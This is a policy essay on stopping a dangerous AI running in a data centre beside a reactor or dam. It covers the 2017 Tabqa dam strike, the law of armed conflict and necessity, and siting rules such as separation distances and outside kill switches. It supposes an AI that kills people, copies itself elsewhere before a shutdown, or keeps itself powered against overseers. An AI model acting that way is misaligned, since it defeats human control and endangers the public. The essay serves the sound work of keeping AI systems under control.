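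Paletta (2016), in *Islamic State Uses Syria's Biggest Dam as Refuge and Potential Weapon*, reported that Islamic State hid important prisoners and senior officials at the dam, convinced that the United States would not bomb it for fear of causing a giant flood. Khan (2016), in *The Islamic State and Water Infrastructure*, adds that the group kept the dam's existing staff and that the Syrian government went on paying them. A spokesman for the American-led coalition later said that the group had used the dam as a headquarters, a prison for high-profile hostages and a training site for its leaders, according to Pellerin (2017), in *Local Forces Launch Daring Assault Behind Enemy Lines in Syria*. The accounts agree on how the group used the dam, but the evidence for its motive comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Paletta, so deliberate shielding is likely but not proven.

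#### The strike of March 26, 2017

The New York Times investigated the bombing of the dam five years later, and Jordan News' *A dam in Syria was on a ‘No-Strike’ list* carries a version of its report. Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, asked a B-52 bomber to strike Islamic State positions at the dam. The first bombs were set to explode in the air to spare the structure. When these failed to dislodge the fighters, the bomber dropped three 2,000-pound bombs set to explode when they hit the concrete. At least one was a bunker buster, designed to penetrate concrete before exploding. Workers found it intact, five floors down in the control tower. Experts told the newspaper that the whole dam might have failed if the bomb had exploded.

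US Central Command, which ran the air war, acknowledges the three bombs but disputes much of the rest:

| Question | Two unnamed former officials | The US military |
|---|---|---|
| What was the target? | The dam | Only the towers attached to it |
| Who approved the strike? | Nobody higher up, because the unit used an emergency self-defence procedure | The command had approved limited strikes on the towers in advance |
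| What did analysts expect? | A military report warned against bombing, because a flood might kill tens of thousands | Strikes on the towers were unlikely to cause structural damage to the dam |

The unit's own record weakens the claim of self-defence, because it gives the purpose as "terrain denial" and does not mention enemy fire. Central Command points out that the dam did not collapse, but this is weak evidence that its analysis was sound, since a bunker buster had failed to explode.

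Two days after the strike, General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, said in a Department of Defense (2017) briefing that the dam was "not a coalition target". He said the coalition used "non-cratering munitions" against military targets at or near it, a term that could describe the first bombs on March 26 but not a bunker buster.

The New York Times reported that the dam was on the military's no-strike list. Scott Murray, a retired Air Force colonel, called it a "restricted target", which in American practice normally means that forces may attack it under specified conditions. His description does not establish that the dam was formally listed as one. The difference has little legal weight. Schmitt calls the no-strike list a "legal red herring" because hitting a listed target is not in itself unlawful, although the listing may be evidence of whether the attackers took proper precautions.

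#### How close the dam came to failing

The bombing wrecked the control room, according to the New York Times. Pumps stopped, flooding short-circuited electrical equipment, and the dam could no longer let water through. Fighting had also damaged the crane that raised the emergency floodgate. Within 24 hours, Islamic State, the Syrian government, Russia and the American-backed forces coordinated a pause in the fighting. A team of 16 workers then repaired the crane, which eventually allowed the gates to open.

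The newspaper also reported that the reservoir quickly rose 50 feet (15 metres), which cannot be right. The lake covers 630 square kilometres, so a rise of that size would take about 9.6 billion cubic metres of water, or nearly four months of inflow even at 1,000 cubic metres a second. Oman Observer's *US-coalition sees no ‘imminent risk’ to Syria’s hydroelectric Tabqa dam* reported that the coalition saw no imminent danger at the time, and that its Syrian allies paused operations for four hours so that engineers could inspect the dam. There is good evidence that the strike disabled the machinery, but it is much less clear how near the water came to the top.

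Townsend had called reports about the dam "crazy". The former officials said some officers who oversaw the air war considered the unit's actions reckless. Montazzoli argues that the facts needed to judge the strike remain classified and that unsubstantiated accusations of war crimes are irresponsible. Under customary law, which governed the strike, much would depend on what the unit knew about the towers, the bombs and the people downstream.

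The dam's wall survived, but losing the control room was still dangerous. Anyone attacking a data centre attached to a dam would have to study what else the building housed. The strike did not settle the battle either, since ground forces completed the capture of the dam only on May 10, 45 days later, according to the coalition's task force, CJTF-OIR.

### The argument for striking anyway

Suppose that overseers have reason to believe an AI beside a reactor or dam will cause mass deaths. An argument for bombing it has four premises:

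1. Left alone, the AI will kill more people than the release would.
2. The strike will end the threat.
3. Nothing less dangerous will end it.
4. The law permits the lesser harm.

The first three are partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the AI would kill N people if nobody stopped it, and s the chance that a strike would prevent this. Let r be the chance that the strike causes a release, and M the number of people the release would kill. On average, the strike saves lives only if:

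p × s × N > r × M

If a milder measure would work with probability d and cause no release, the strike's added benefit is only p × (s − d) × N. The table uses invented figures: a 1% chance that the AI kills a million people and a 10% chance that the strike causes a flood that kills 20,000.

| Situation | Average deaths the strike prevents | Average deaths from the flood |
|---|---|---|
| The strike is certain to work and nothing else would | 10,000 | 2,000 |
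| Copies elsewhere cut its chance of success to 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| It is certain to work, but disconnection would work 90% of the time | 1,000 more than disconnection | 2,000 |

#### Will the AI kill more people than the release?

Druzin and colleagues write that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, though people generally agree that the risk is not zero. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent irreversible harm. The principle supports acting early against a dangerous AI, but they use it to argue for regulation. It also applies to the reactor, since deaths from a radioactive release are irreversible too.

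In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. That figure concerns the technology as a whole, so it cannot simply be used as p for one system in one building. Goldstein also stresses how hard it is to measure what an AI can do or interpret how it works.

Comparing expected deaths is too permissive when the stakes are this high, because almost any suspicion would justify a strike. If N is eight billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction equals 8,000 expected deaths, enough to justify the strike in the first row of the table. A government should therefore need evidence about the particular AI, such as an attack it has already carried out or a weapon it is building.

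But a government can't reasonably wait for certainty. Goldstein expects some AI capabilities to grow in sudden jumps, so a government that waited for proof might no longer be able to act. This is the best reason to accept the first premise on incomplete evidence.

#### Will the strike end the threat?

A strike, like disconnection, does not affect copies of the AI elsewhere. Goldstein notes that the opponent could be a single AI or a swarm of identical agents working together. The strike might also destroy the records that would show whether copies exist.

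A strike could make a surviving copy of the AI more dangerous. In the bargaining model that Goldstein uses, two sides in conflict usually do better by making a deal, because fighting destroys things that both want. Human enemies can sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or civilians. An AI may have neither, so the two sides would have fewer natural limits to agree on. If the AI had been holding back in the hope of a deal, a strike could remove its reason to do so. The second premise is strongest when investigators have good evidence that the data centre holds the only copy.

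#### Will nothing else work?

The possibility of disconnecting the AI makes the third premise implausible when the operator cooperates, and doubtful when police surround the site. The case for a strike is stronger when a wartime enemy defends the building and keeps restoring its power. It also depends on how much time is available. The coalition could wait 45 days for ground troops to take Tabqa, but an AI about to release a pathogen might leave only hours to act.

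Even then, anyone making the argument has to explain why the strike must endanger the reactor or dam. If a small, accurate weapon can disable the data centre with almost no risk of a release, the dilemma largely disappears. The argument is needed only where no such weapon would work, perhaps because the computers are deep inside the dam or share a building with the plant's safety equipment, and few data centres are likely to fit that description.

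### Does the law permit the lesser harm?

Between parties to Protocol I, Article 56 rules out a lesser-harm argument, because its exceptions depend on support for military operations, not on how dangerous the AI is.

The argument from extreme danger is easier to make under the US view, which rejects Article 56. Montazzoli writes that the ordinary rules let an attacker consider how likely the harm is, and so encourage precise weapons and careful methods. He argues that Article 56 bans an attack because of possible harm, however unlikely. This overstates the ban if "may cause" means "objectively foreseeable", as participants in the drafting wrote. An editor's introduction to his essay adds that leaving a dam in enemy hands can put more civilians at risk than trying to recapture it, because the enemy may itself flood the valley. The same could be true of leaving a dangerous AI in control of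 the gates.

Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, rather than lives lost with lives saved. Stopping an AI that is planning a pandemic for its own reasons may save many people without weakening any enemy's forces, so a government would need another legal ground for the strike.

#### Necessity as an excuse

In the law of state responsibility, necessity excuses an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Article 25 of the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires the act to be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the rule it broke excludes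 that defence.

The last condition probably rules out necessity as an excuse in wartime. States wrote the laws of armed conflict for emergencies, and the ICRC explains that these laws allow the excuse only where they provide for it. Article 56 has no clause allowing it.

A state that struck a foreign host in peacetime would have to excuse its breach of the UN Charter's ban on force. Necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory rule, which states cannot set aside by agreement, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as peremptory. Some scholars argue that smaller uses of force fall outside the peremptory rule, so necessity might excuse them. That argument does little to justify a strike that endangers a reactor, because such a strike would be hard to call small and would threaten an essential interest of the host state.

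The best precedent for the plea of necessity is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck in international waters to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission, which drafted Article 25, used the case as an example. But the oil was already leaking, and the bombing did not put a city at risk.

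A dispute over dams on the Danube is a less encouraging precedent. Hungary abandoned work on a joint project with Czechoslovakia in 1989 and pleaded ecological necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest but rejected the plea. It found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. A government that pleaded necessity because it feared a foreign AI could fail for the same three reasons, particularly if its own companies had trained the model.

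#### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

Supporters of a strike could also cite the International Court's advisory opinion of July 8, 1996, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

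The argument is that if the law may allow a nuclear weapon to be used to save one state, it should allow a conventional bomb to be used to save humanity. This has some force, since a bomb beside a reactor would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon dropped on a city. But the Court left the question open and did not grant permission. It also found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons, whereas Article 56 specifically bans certain attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. The passage is limited to self-defence, which requires an armed attack, and the Court held that even self-defence must respect the laws of armed conflict. The opinion would therefore do little for a state that only feared an AI, though it might help one that an AI was already destroying.

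#### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed its air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if this was the only way to stop hijackers from using it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on February 15, 2006. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violated their human dignity and right to life. The court rejected the argument that the passengers' lives could be taken because they would die soon anyway, and noted how little officials on the ground could know for certain about what was happening on board. It also found that the constitution did not allow this use of the armed forces.

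People who live below a dam have an even stronger claim than those passengers, because they would probably survive if nobody bombed the dam. But shooting down an airliner is certain to kill everyone on board, while a strike beside a reactor may carry only a small risk of a radioactive release. States routinely impose small risks on innocent people, for instance by licensing the reactor. The ruling is therefore a strong argument against a strike that planners expect to cause a release, and a much weaker one against a strike with only a remote chance of causing one.

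The ruling applies German constitutional law and does not bind other countries. The court did not rule on war, or on whether the state may ask more of its citizens when an attack aims to destroy the political community. It accepted that shooting down an aircraft carrying nobody, or only the attackers, would not violate dignity or the right to life. By that reasoning, a government could destroy an evacuated data centre if doing so put nobody outside it at risk.

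## Siting rules that could prevent the situation

Once an AI is running beside a reactor or dam, most ways of stopping it carry some risk to the installation. Planners could avoid much of that risk by keeping the two apart, or by wiring them so that someone can switch off the data centre from outside the site without disturbing the plant. Existing rules require little of this. The laws of armed conflict impose only a weak duty on where armies place their assets, safety regulators focus mainly on accidents, and grid regulators focus on reliable supply.

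### What the laws of armed conflict ask of planners

Article 56(5) of Protocol I imposes a duty to "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives near dams and reactors, with an exception for weapons and troops that only defend them. Zeith and Giorgou stress that the duty is not absolute. A state that sees no alternative may put a military objective near a plant, but it should keep the objective off the plant's own site if it can. By that reasoning, an army that wanted reactor power for its targeting AI should prefer to house the system near the plant rather than on its site.

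Article 58 requires defending states, as far as they feasibly can, to try to move civilians and civilian property away from military objectives, to avoid putting such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions. Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* considers this a rule of customary law, which would bind the United States too. Some states objected that they could hardly comply, most strongly Switzerland, because its people, industry and likely battlefields share the same valleys. No one is criminally liable for breaching Article 58, although using human shields is a crime.

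It is less clear that either article applies in peacetime, since both address "the Parties to the conflict". Quéguiner reads the duty about populated areas as covering fixed military objectives in peace as well as war. This reading is sensible because nobody can move a barracks or a data centre once fighting begins.

Gabija Grigaitė makes a similar argument on the ICRC's law and policy blog, using a military training area that Lithuania announced at the end of 2025. The army compared seven sites and chose one that reportedly contains twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the official explanation seems to count only people inside the boundary, and it gives no distances to power or water facilities. Grigaitė adds that the law sets no fixed distance. A government planning a military data centre could make the same mistake if it assessed the plot but not a neighbouring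 reactor.

Siting rules may apply to shared computer networks as well as physical distance. Lasley (2025), in *Commingled Nuclear and Cyber Facilities*, argues that a state that puts nuclear facilities and cyberweapons development on the same network must separate them under Article 58. He draws on the commentary in the Tallinn Manual, under which proximity can be virtual. He also claims that such a state forfeits the legal protection of its nuclear facilities. That claim goes too far for a power station, which Article 56 protects even when it is a military objective, but the duty to separate the networks does not depend on it.

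Even on the broadest reading, both articles apply only to military objectives, so neither would apply if a company built a civilian AI data centre beside a reactor's fence. If an army rented the machines five years later, the duty to avoid the location would arise after the centre was already there. Any siting rule for civilian AI therefore has to come from another source.

### What nuclear and dam regulators check

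Nuclear regulators examine what is near a reactor. The IAEA's standard on site evaluation covers nearby man-made hazards, such as explosions, fires and aircraft crashes, and calls for operators to keep reviewing them during the plant's life. It binds only states that adopt it. In the United States, the NRC requires applicants for new reactors to show that nearby transport routes and industrial and military facilities pose no undue risk. A data centre poses some of these hazards, mainly because its diesel tanks and large batteries can burn.

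An applicant to the NRC must assess whether fuel at a neighbouring facility could explode. The applicant does not have to consider whether that facility might attract a missile, because the NRC does not require owners to design a plant against attack by an enemy of the United States.

Each American reactor also has an exclusion area, usually extending several hundred metres, in which the licence holder must have authority over all activities and be able to remove people and property. Unrelated businesses may operate there if they create no significant hazard to the public. The licence holder might therefore be able to evict a data centre from this area without any new law on AI. This is an inference, and a court might reject it because the power exists for radiation safety. The NRC does not control what neighbours build outside the boundary, but it does supervise changes to the plant itself,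 such as a new cable from the switchyard. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to finish revising its rules by November 2026, so some of these details may have changed.

American dam regulators classify a dam by the harm its failure would do, regardless of its condition. If failure would probably kill someone, the dam has "high hazard potential" and has to meet stricter standards. A data centre built at the foot of a remote dam could move the dam into that class, because its staff, including a night shift, would be in the path of the water. This gives the dam's owner a reason to object to the data centre, but the rules don't address the risk that an enemy could cause the flood.

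The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses most non-federal hydroelectric dams and controls what licence holders let others build on project land. It also regulates the interstate grid, so at these dams FERC alone could set conditions on both the building that houses an AI system and its power supply. At a reactor, FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would both have to act.

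### What the federal grid rules cover

FERC has been rewriting the terms on which data centres connect to the grid. In December 2025 it ordered PJM, the eastern grid operator, to set clear terms for customers that share a connection with a power station. On June 18, 2026, it accepted some of PJM's proposals, rejected others and asked for more changes, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

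Such customers can choose from three new services once they become available, one of them interim. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026) explains that customers with "firm" service reserve a set amount of grid power for at least a year. Those with "non-firm" service accept that the grid may not always be able to supply them.

These services govern the power a data centre takes from the grid. If PJM interrupted that supply, a data centre with a direct cable from a reactor could keep running.

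FERC also defines co-location by electrical connection rather than geography. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) repeats its definition of a co-located customer as one physically connected to a power station on the station's side of the point where the station joins the grid. Once the campus at Susquehanna takes all its power through the grid, it will no longer fit this definition, even though an air force attacking it would still be striking right beside two reactors.

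That order, also of June 18, opened a separate case about PJM's large customers that are not co-located and suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts. FERC issued similar orders for the other regional grid operators it regulates, six regions in all, with replies due by August 17, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* (2026). FERC may have ruled on the replies since. It listed studies, costs, flexible service and operating requirements as subjects, but not the danger of being next to a reactor.

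PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak load would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them.

### Texas and the remote switch

Texas has gone further than FERC towards letting someone outside the site cut a data centre's power. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect data centres and other large users when the grid is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call this a "kill switch". Utilities must arrange for the necessary equipment before a new large user connects.

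The state's Public Utility Commission first tested the law's co-location rules in July 2026. Developers wanted to connect a 260-megawatt AI data centre to a 265.5-megawatt wind farm that already had another data centre of about the same size behind its meter. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes the dispute. The developers argued that the grid could lose only what the wind farm produced, so making both data centres shut down would count the same electricity twice. ERCOT replied that this reasoning would let companies attach huge data centres to small generators, leaving it unable to curtail most of the load.

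The commission sided with ERCOT. In an emergency, both data centres must drop their full load of 525.5 megawatts within 30 minutes of an instruction. If necessary, the new one must be cut off at a physical breaker, according to Utility Dive. The developers warned that shutting down so fast would break servers and lose data, but the commission treated that as a commercial risk they had chosen to take. The conditions bind future owners, and the commission will review them in three to five years.

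Texas requires the wind farm to make all its output available to the grid when the data centre disconnects. The same condition would be useful for a nuclear plant, because the plant would need a grid connection big enough for its full output, and that connection could carry the surplus power after a disconnection. It is still unclear whether Texas will apply its conditions to a reactor. In late July, an application by Amazon and the power company Vistra for a campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant was pending.

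On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the grid, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its studies. The audit covers funding, power, water, community relations and ownership but, according to White & Case, not what the computers will be used for.

### Defence policy pulls the other way

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), on May 23, 2025. It calls for AI computing at military bases, national security sites and national laboratories to have power that "cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures". Overseers of a misbehaving AI want a power supply that someone outside can interrupt, which is nearly the opposite of what the order calls for.

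The order requires the Energy Secretary to start a process for designating AI data centres at Department of Energy sites, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defence facilities "where appropriate". The power stations these data centres need, including reactors, are to count as defence critical electric infrastructure. The order also sets a goal of having the first privately funded reactor running on a Department of Energy site within 30 months, by November 2027.

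The order names no data centre, and there seems to be no public list of any designated since. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power generation: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Designating a data centre at one of these sites would be a separate step. A designation might not be made public, because federal law exempts sensitive information about critical electric infrastructure from disclosure.

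A designation would not by itself make a data centre a military objective, but an enemy could cite it as grounds for treating the data centre as one. It would also put a reactor in the same official category of defence infrastructure, which is roughly what states are meant to avoid under Article 56(5). That article does not bind the United States, but the customary duty to take precautions still applies, and distance is one way to meet it. Idaho National Laboratory covers about 2,300 square kilometres of mostly empty desert, so a data centre there could stand several kilometres from any reactor, whereas Oak Ridge has a city beside it.

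The designation could also conflict with the Texas rules. Senate Bill 6 requires large "non-critical" customers to accept disconnection, and the owner of a designated data centre might argue that the site is critical. In a declared grid emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect defence infrastructure. A state operator might then try to disconnect a data centre that the federal government wants to keep powered.

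### Building far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known advice on where to put AI data centres. Under its deterrence plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would threaten sabotage that could go as far as air strikes. It therefore recommends building large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not put a city in the crossfire.

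This is good advice about cities, but it could make the problem with reactors worse. Regulators already keep reactors away from large towns, and big dams are often in the mountains, so a company looking for a remote site with a gigawatt of power might end up beside one. The advice should also cover staying away from installations that could cause city-scale damage from a distance.

The same paper's ladder of possible attacks includes cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres "or corresponding power plants", without distinguishing gas-fired plants from nuclear ones. Between parties to Protocol I, Article 56 would usually prohibit physical attacks on a nuclear plant, and any cyberattack that could foreseeably cause a release.

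Critics can object that a remote site is easier to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise a proposed American superintelligence project in the desert on these grounds, calling it "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Yet their own scheme needs data centres to be vulnerable, because otherwise the threat of sabotage would deter nobody. They even want states to agree not to fortify data centres. They estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long.

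Putting a data centre beside a reactor offers some of the same protection for much less money. Anyone who takes their scheme seriously should therefore oppose co-location with reactors, although they do not draw that conclusion in their siting advice. The data centre's owner will see it differently. A government that fears a strike has little reason to choose an exposed site unless its rivals do too.

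Dispersal is a harder problem. Few places can supply a gigawatt, so a rule against building near large power stations might lead companies to split one campus into many small ones. If a state has a 90% chance of disabling any one site, it has the same chance of stopping an AI project that depends on a single site. If the project has ten sites and can continue with any one of them, the chance of stopping it falls to 0.9^10, or about 35%, assuming that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The same arithmetic applies to a government opening breakers in its own country, though its chance at each site should be much higher. A siting rule should therefore move large data centres away from these power stations without giving companies a reason to break them up.

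Co-location also has advantages. A reactor produces steady power day and night. The US Energy Department noted in October 2025 that putting a large customer near a new generator could reduce the grid upgrades both would need. A guarded site also makes a model's weights harder to steal, which matters because cutting the site's power would not stop a stolen copy. For an ordinary data centre serving hospitals and banks, these benefits probably outweigh the remote chance that someone will have to shut it down by force. The case for special rules is strongest for the most capable AI systems and for military ones.

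### Six possible rules

No government or author seems to have proposed a full set of siting rules for AI beside reactors and dams. The table lists six possible rules and their sources.

| Rule | Origin | Cases it helps most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum separation | Inference from Articles 56(5) and 58 | Held site, foreign host, wartime enemy | More land and longer power lines |
| A supply the grid operator can open from outside | Texas law for grid emergencies, extended here to AI | Cooperative operator, held site | A new target for hackers, and bigger backup systems |
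| No shared control, cooling or backup | Lasley for networks, inference for the rest | All four | Duplicate equipment |
| No frontier AI on a reactor's dedicated line | Inference | Held site, wartime enemy | Slower and dearer power for AI companies |
| Declared site lists | The India–Pakistan agreement, extended here to data centres | Foreign host, wartime enemy | Information that also helps attackers |
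| Inspection | Hendrycks and colleagues, for AI projects in general | Foreign host | Exposure of commercial and military secrets |

#### Minimum separation

The NRC's guidance on accidental explosions gives a rough sense of the distances involved. It treats a plant's important structures as safe from blast beyond

R = 18 × W^(1/3)

where R is in metres and W is the equivalent weight of TNT in kilograms. A drone carrying 40 kilograms gives about 62 metres. A 2,000-pound bomb contains roughly 430 kilograms of explosive, which gives about 136 metres. The guidance was not written for air raids, and this formula leaves out flying fragments, fires and weapons that miss.

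The better reason for a longer distance is that weapons can miss their target. A separation of one or two kilometres would put a reactor well outside the blast of a bomb aimed at the data centre, and would give police room to surround the building without fighting beside the switchyard. It would not stop a drone that had gone off course from reaching the plant. Siting rules should measure the distance from the nearest equipment the plant needs for cooling, including its power lines and water intake, not just from the reactor.

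The important parts of a dam are the wall, the gates and the control room. A rule could forbid data centres inside the structure, on top of it or at its foot.

The added cost of siting an AI campus farther from the plant looks modest. A high-voltage line costs perhaps a few million dollars a kilometre, while a large AI campus costs billions. A longer line also gives overseers more places away from the plant where they can cut the supply.

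#### A switch outside the fence

Texas requires data centres to allow remote disconnection and still attracts them. Its rule would need three changes to work against an AI. The grid operator would need legal authority to disconnect a data centre even when the grid is healthy. It would also have to act without the 60 minutes' notice that ERCOT should give "when practicable", because an AI could use that hour to copy itself elsewhere. The reactor's control room would still need a warning, sent over a channel the AI cannot read.

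The third change concerns backup power. Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT can in some circumstances tell a large customer to run its own generators instead of reducing its load, which helps the grid but keeps the AI running. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that co-location in Texas now "essentially requires full backup capacity", but later told Utility Dive that this was an untested assumption. White & Case also expects that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-lasting batteries and power systems with no grid connection.

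The worst arrangement would be a reactor that supplies only the AI and has no grid connection, since disconnecting the AI would leave the plant with no customer and no outside power. A rule for AI would have to require the reactor to keep its grid connection. It would also have to limit on-site fuel and batteries, or put them behind the same switch as the AI's main power supply. Ordinary customers who need backup power would have fair grounds to object to these restrictions.

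Hackers could also attack a remote switch. The damage should stay small if the switch can disconnect only the data centre and nothing on that circuit serves the plant. In the foreign host case, the switch helps only if the host is willing to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches controlled by several states, but a host would have to accept one before any dispute arose.

#### Separate systems

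If the data centre and the plant share no important systems, engineers can switch off one without first studying the other. This helps in every case, even the easiest. Lasley recommends network segmentation, firewalls, access controls, regular software updates and monitoring. The NRC already applies a similar principle to physical equipment. Reactors on one site may share safety systems only if sharing would not significantly impair those systems. Extending that principle to a neighbour's computers would be a small step.

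Siting rules should ban three tempting arrangements outright. The first is a shared fuel store, because in a siege the AI would use diesel that the reactor's cooling pumps need. The second is a shared cooling system, because shutting down one side would cause problems for the other. The third is giving an AI that runs in the data centre any part in controlling the reactor or the dam's gates, however useful its advice might be.

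Keeping the plant's equipment separate from the data centre's gives up some of the efficiency that designers hoped to gain by combining them. This may matter most for small reactors sold together with a data centre, as Rosatom now offers, because sharing equipment is part of the appeal. The loss is still small for the protection that separation provides, and the risk of an ordinary accident is enough to justify much of it.

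#### No frontier AI on a reactor's line

A regulator could forbid companies to run frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) on a reactor's dedicated line, while still letting them buy nuclear electricity through the grid. This would weaken an enemy's argument that the reactor directly supports a military AI, and a utility, rather than the plant, would usually control the breaker. But if a company only changed its contract, as happened at Susquehanna, the AI would still be next to the reactor. The rule therefore works only if the regulator also requires a minimum distance between them.

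A ban on running frontier models beside a reactor would be hard to enforce. A company can change what its computers are running within minutes, and the definition of a frontier model would need constant revision. A limit on the number of advanced chips would be easier to check, though a single rack may be enough to run a copy of a large model. A chip limit would therefore restrict large-scale training and use at the site but would not keep every dangerous AI away.

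A narrower ban, covering only military AI at these sites, would be easier to apply because an army knows which data centres it rents. It would also closely follow the wording of Article 56(5). Executive Order 14299 encourages such siting, so the United States is unlikely to adopt either the narrow or the broader ban soon.

#### Declared lists

India and Pakistan already exchange the coordinates of their nuclear installations. States could include in such exchanges any large data centre within a few kilometres of a reactor or major dam, with a contact who can be reached at any hour. In a crisis, another government could then ask the host to open a particular breaker to cut power to the data centre. Having a listed contact would also make it harder for the host to deny receiving the request.

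Publishing a site's coordinates would reveal little, since Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find even undeclared data centres. Wiring diagrams are more sensitive, because a diagram that shows an attacker which lines to spare would also show a saboteur which ones to cut. States might publish the locations and give the diagrams to a neutral body that would release them only in an emergency.

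There is no obvious forum for negotiating such lists. The Salon commentary suggested that the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, held every five years, could discuss how to protect power plants in wartime. That discussion could include data centres, but negotiators have struggled for decades to agree on reactors alone.

#### Inspection

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to inspect AI projects, so that states do not sabotage data centres that only run consumer services. They consider it "speculative but increasingly plausible" that the inspectors could eventually be AI systems, which would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied, without revealing secrets. This is awkward when the concern is misbehaving AI, because both sides would have to trust one AI's verdict on another.

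Compliance with siting rules would be much easier to check than the AI itself, because an engineer can measure a distance, trace a cable and watch someone open a breaker without learning anything about the model. Overseers would learn more about their chances of stopping the AI from a yearly test of the outside switch, with the reactor's operators taking part, than from a long report on its code. Companies would lose some computing time during these tests. A military host would probably refuse foreign inspectors, so inspection would do little in wartime.

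### Sites that already exist

New rules usually exempt existing buildings. FERC has said its case about PJM's large customers is meant to set rules for the future, not to disrupt existing commercial arrangements. A minimum-distance rule would probably also exempt existing data centres, so those at Susquehanna and Kalinin would stay where they are.

Wiring is easier to change than location. While a reactor is shut down for refuelling, owners could install an outside switch, separate the fuel stores and move a data centre's supply onto its own circuit. At a dam, they could do much of the same work in a dry season, when the gates are needed least. AI companies tend to ask for more power, and regulators could require these changes before approving an owner's next request.
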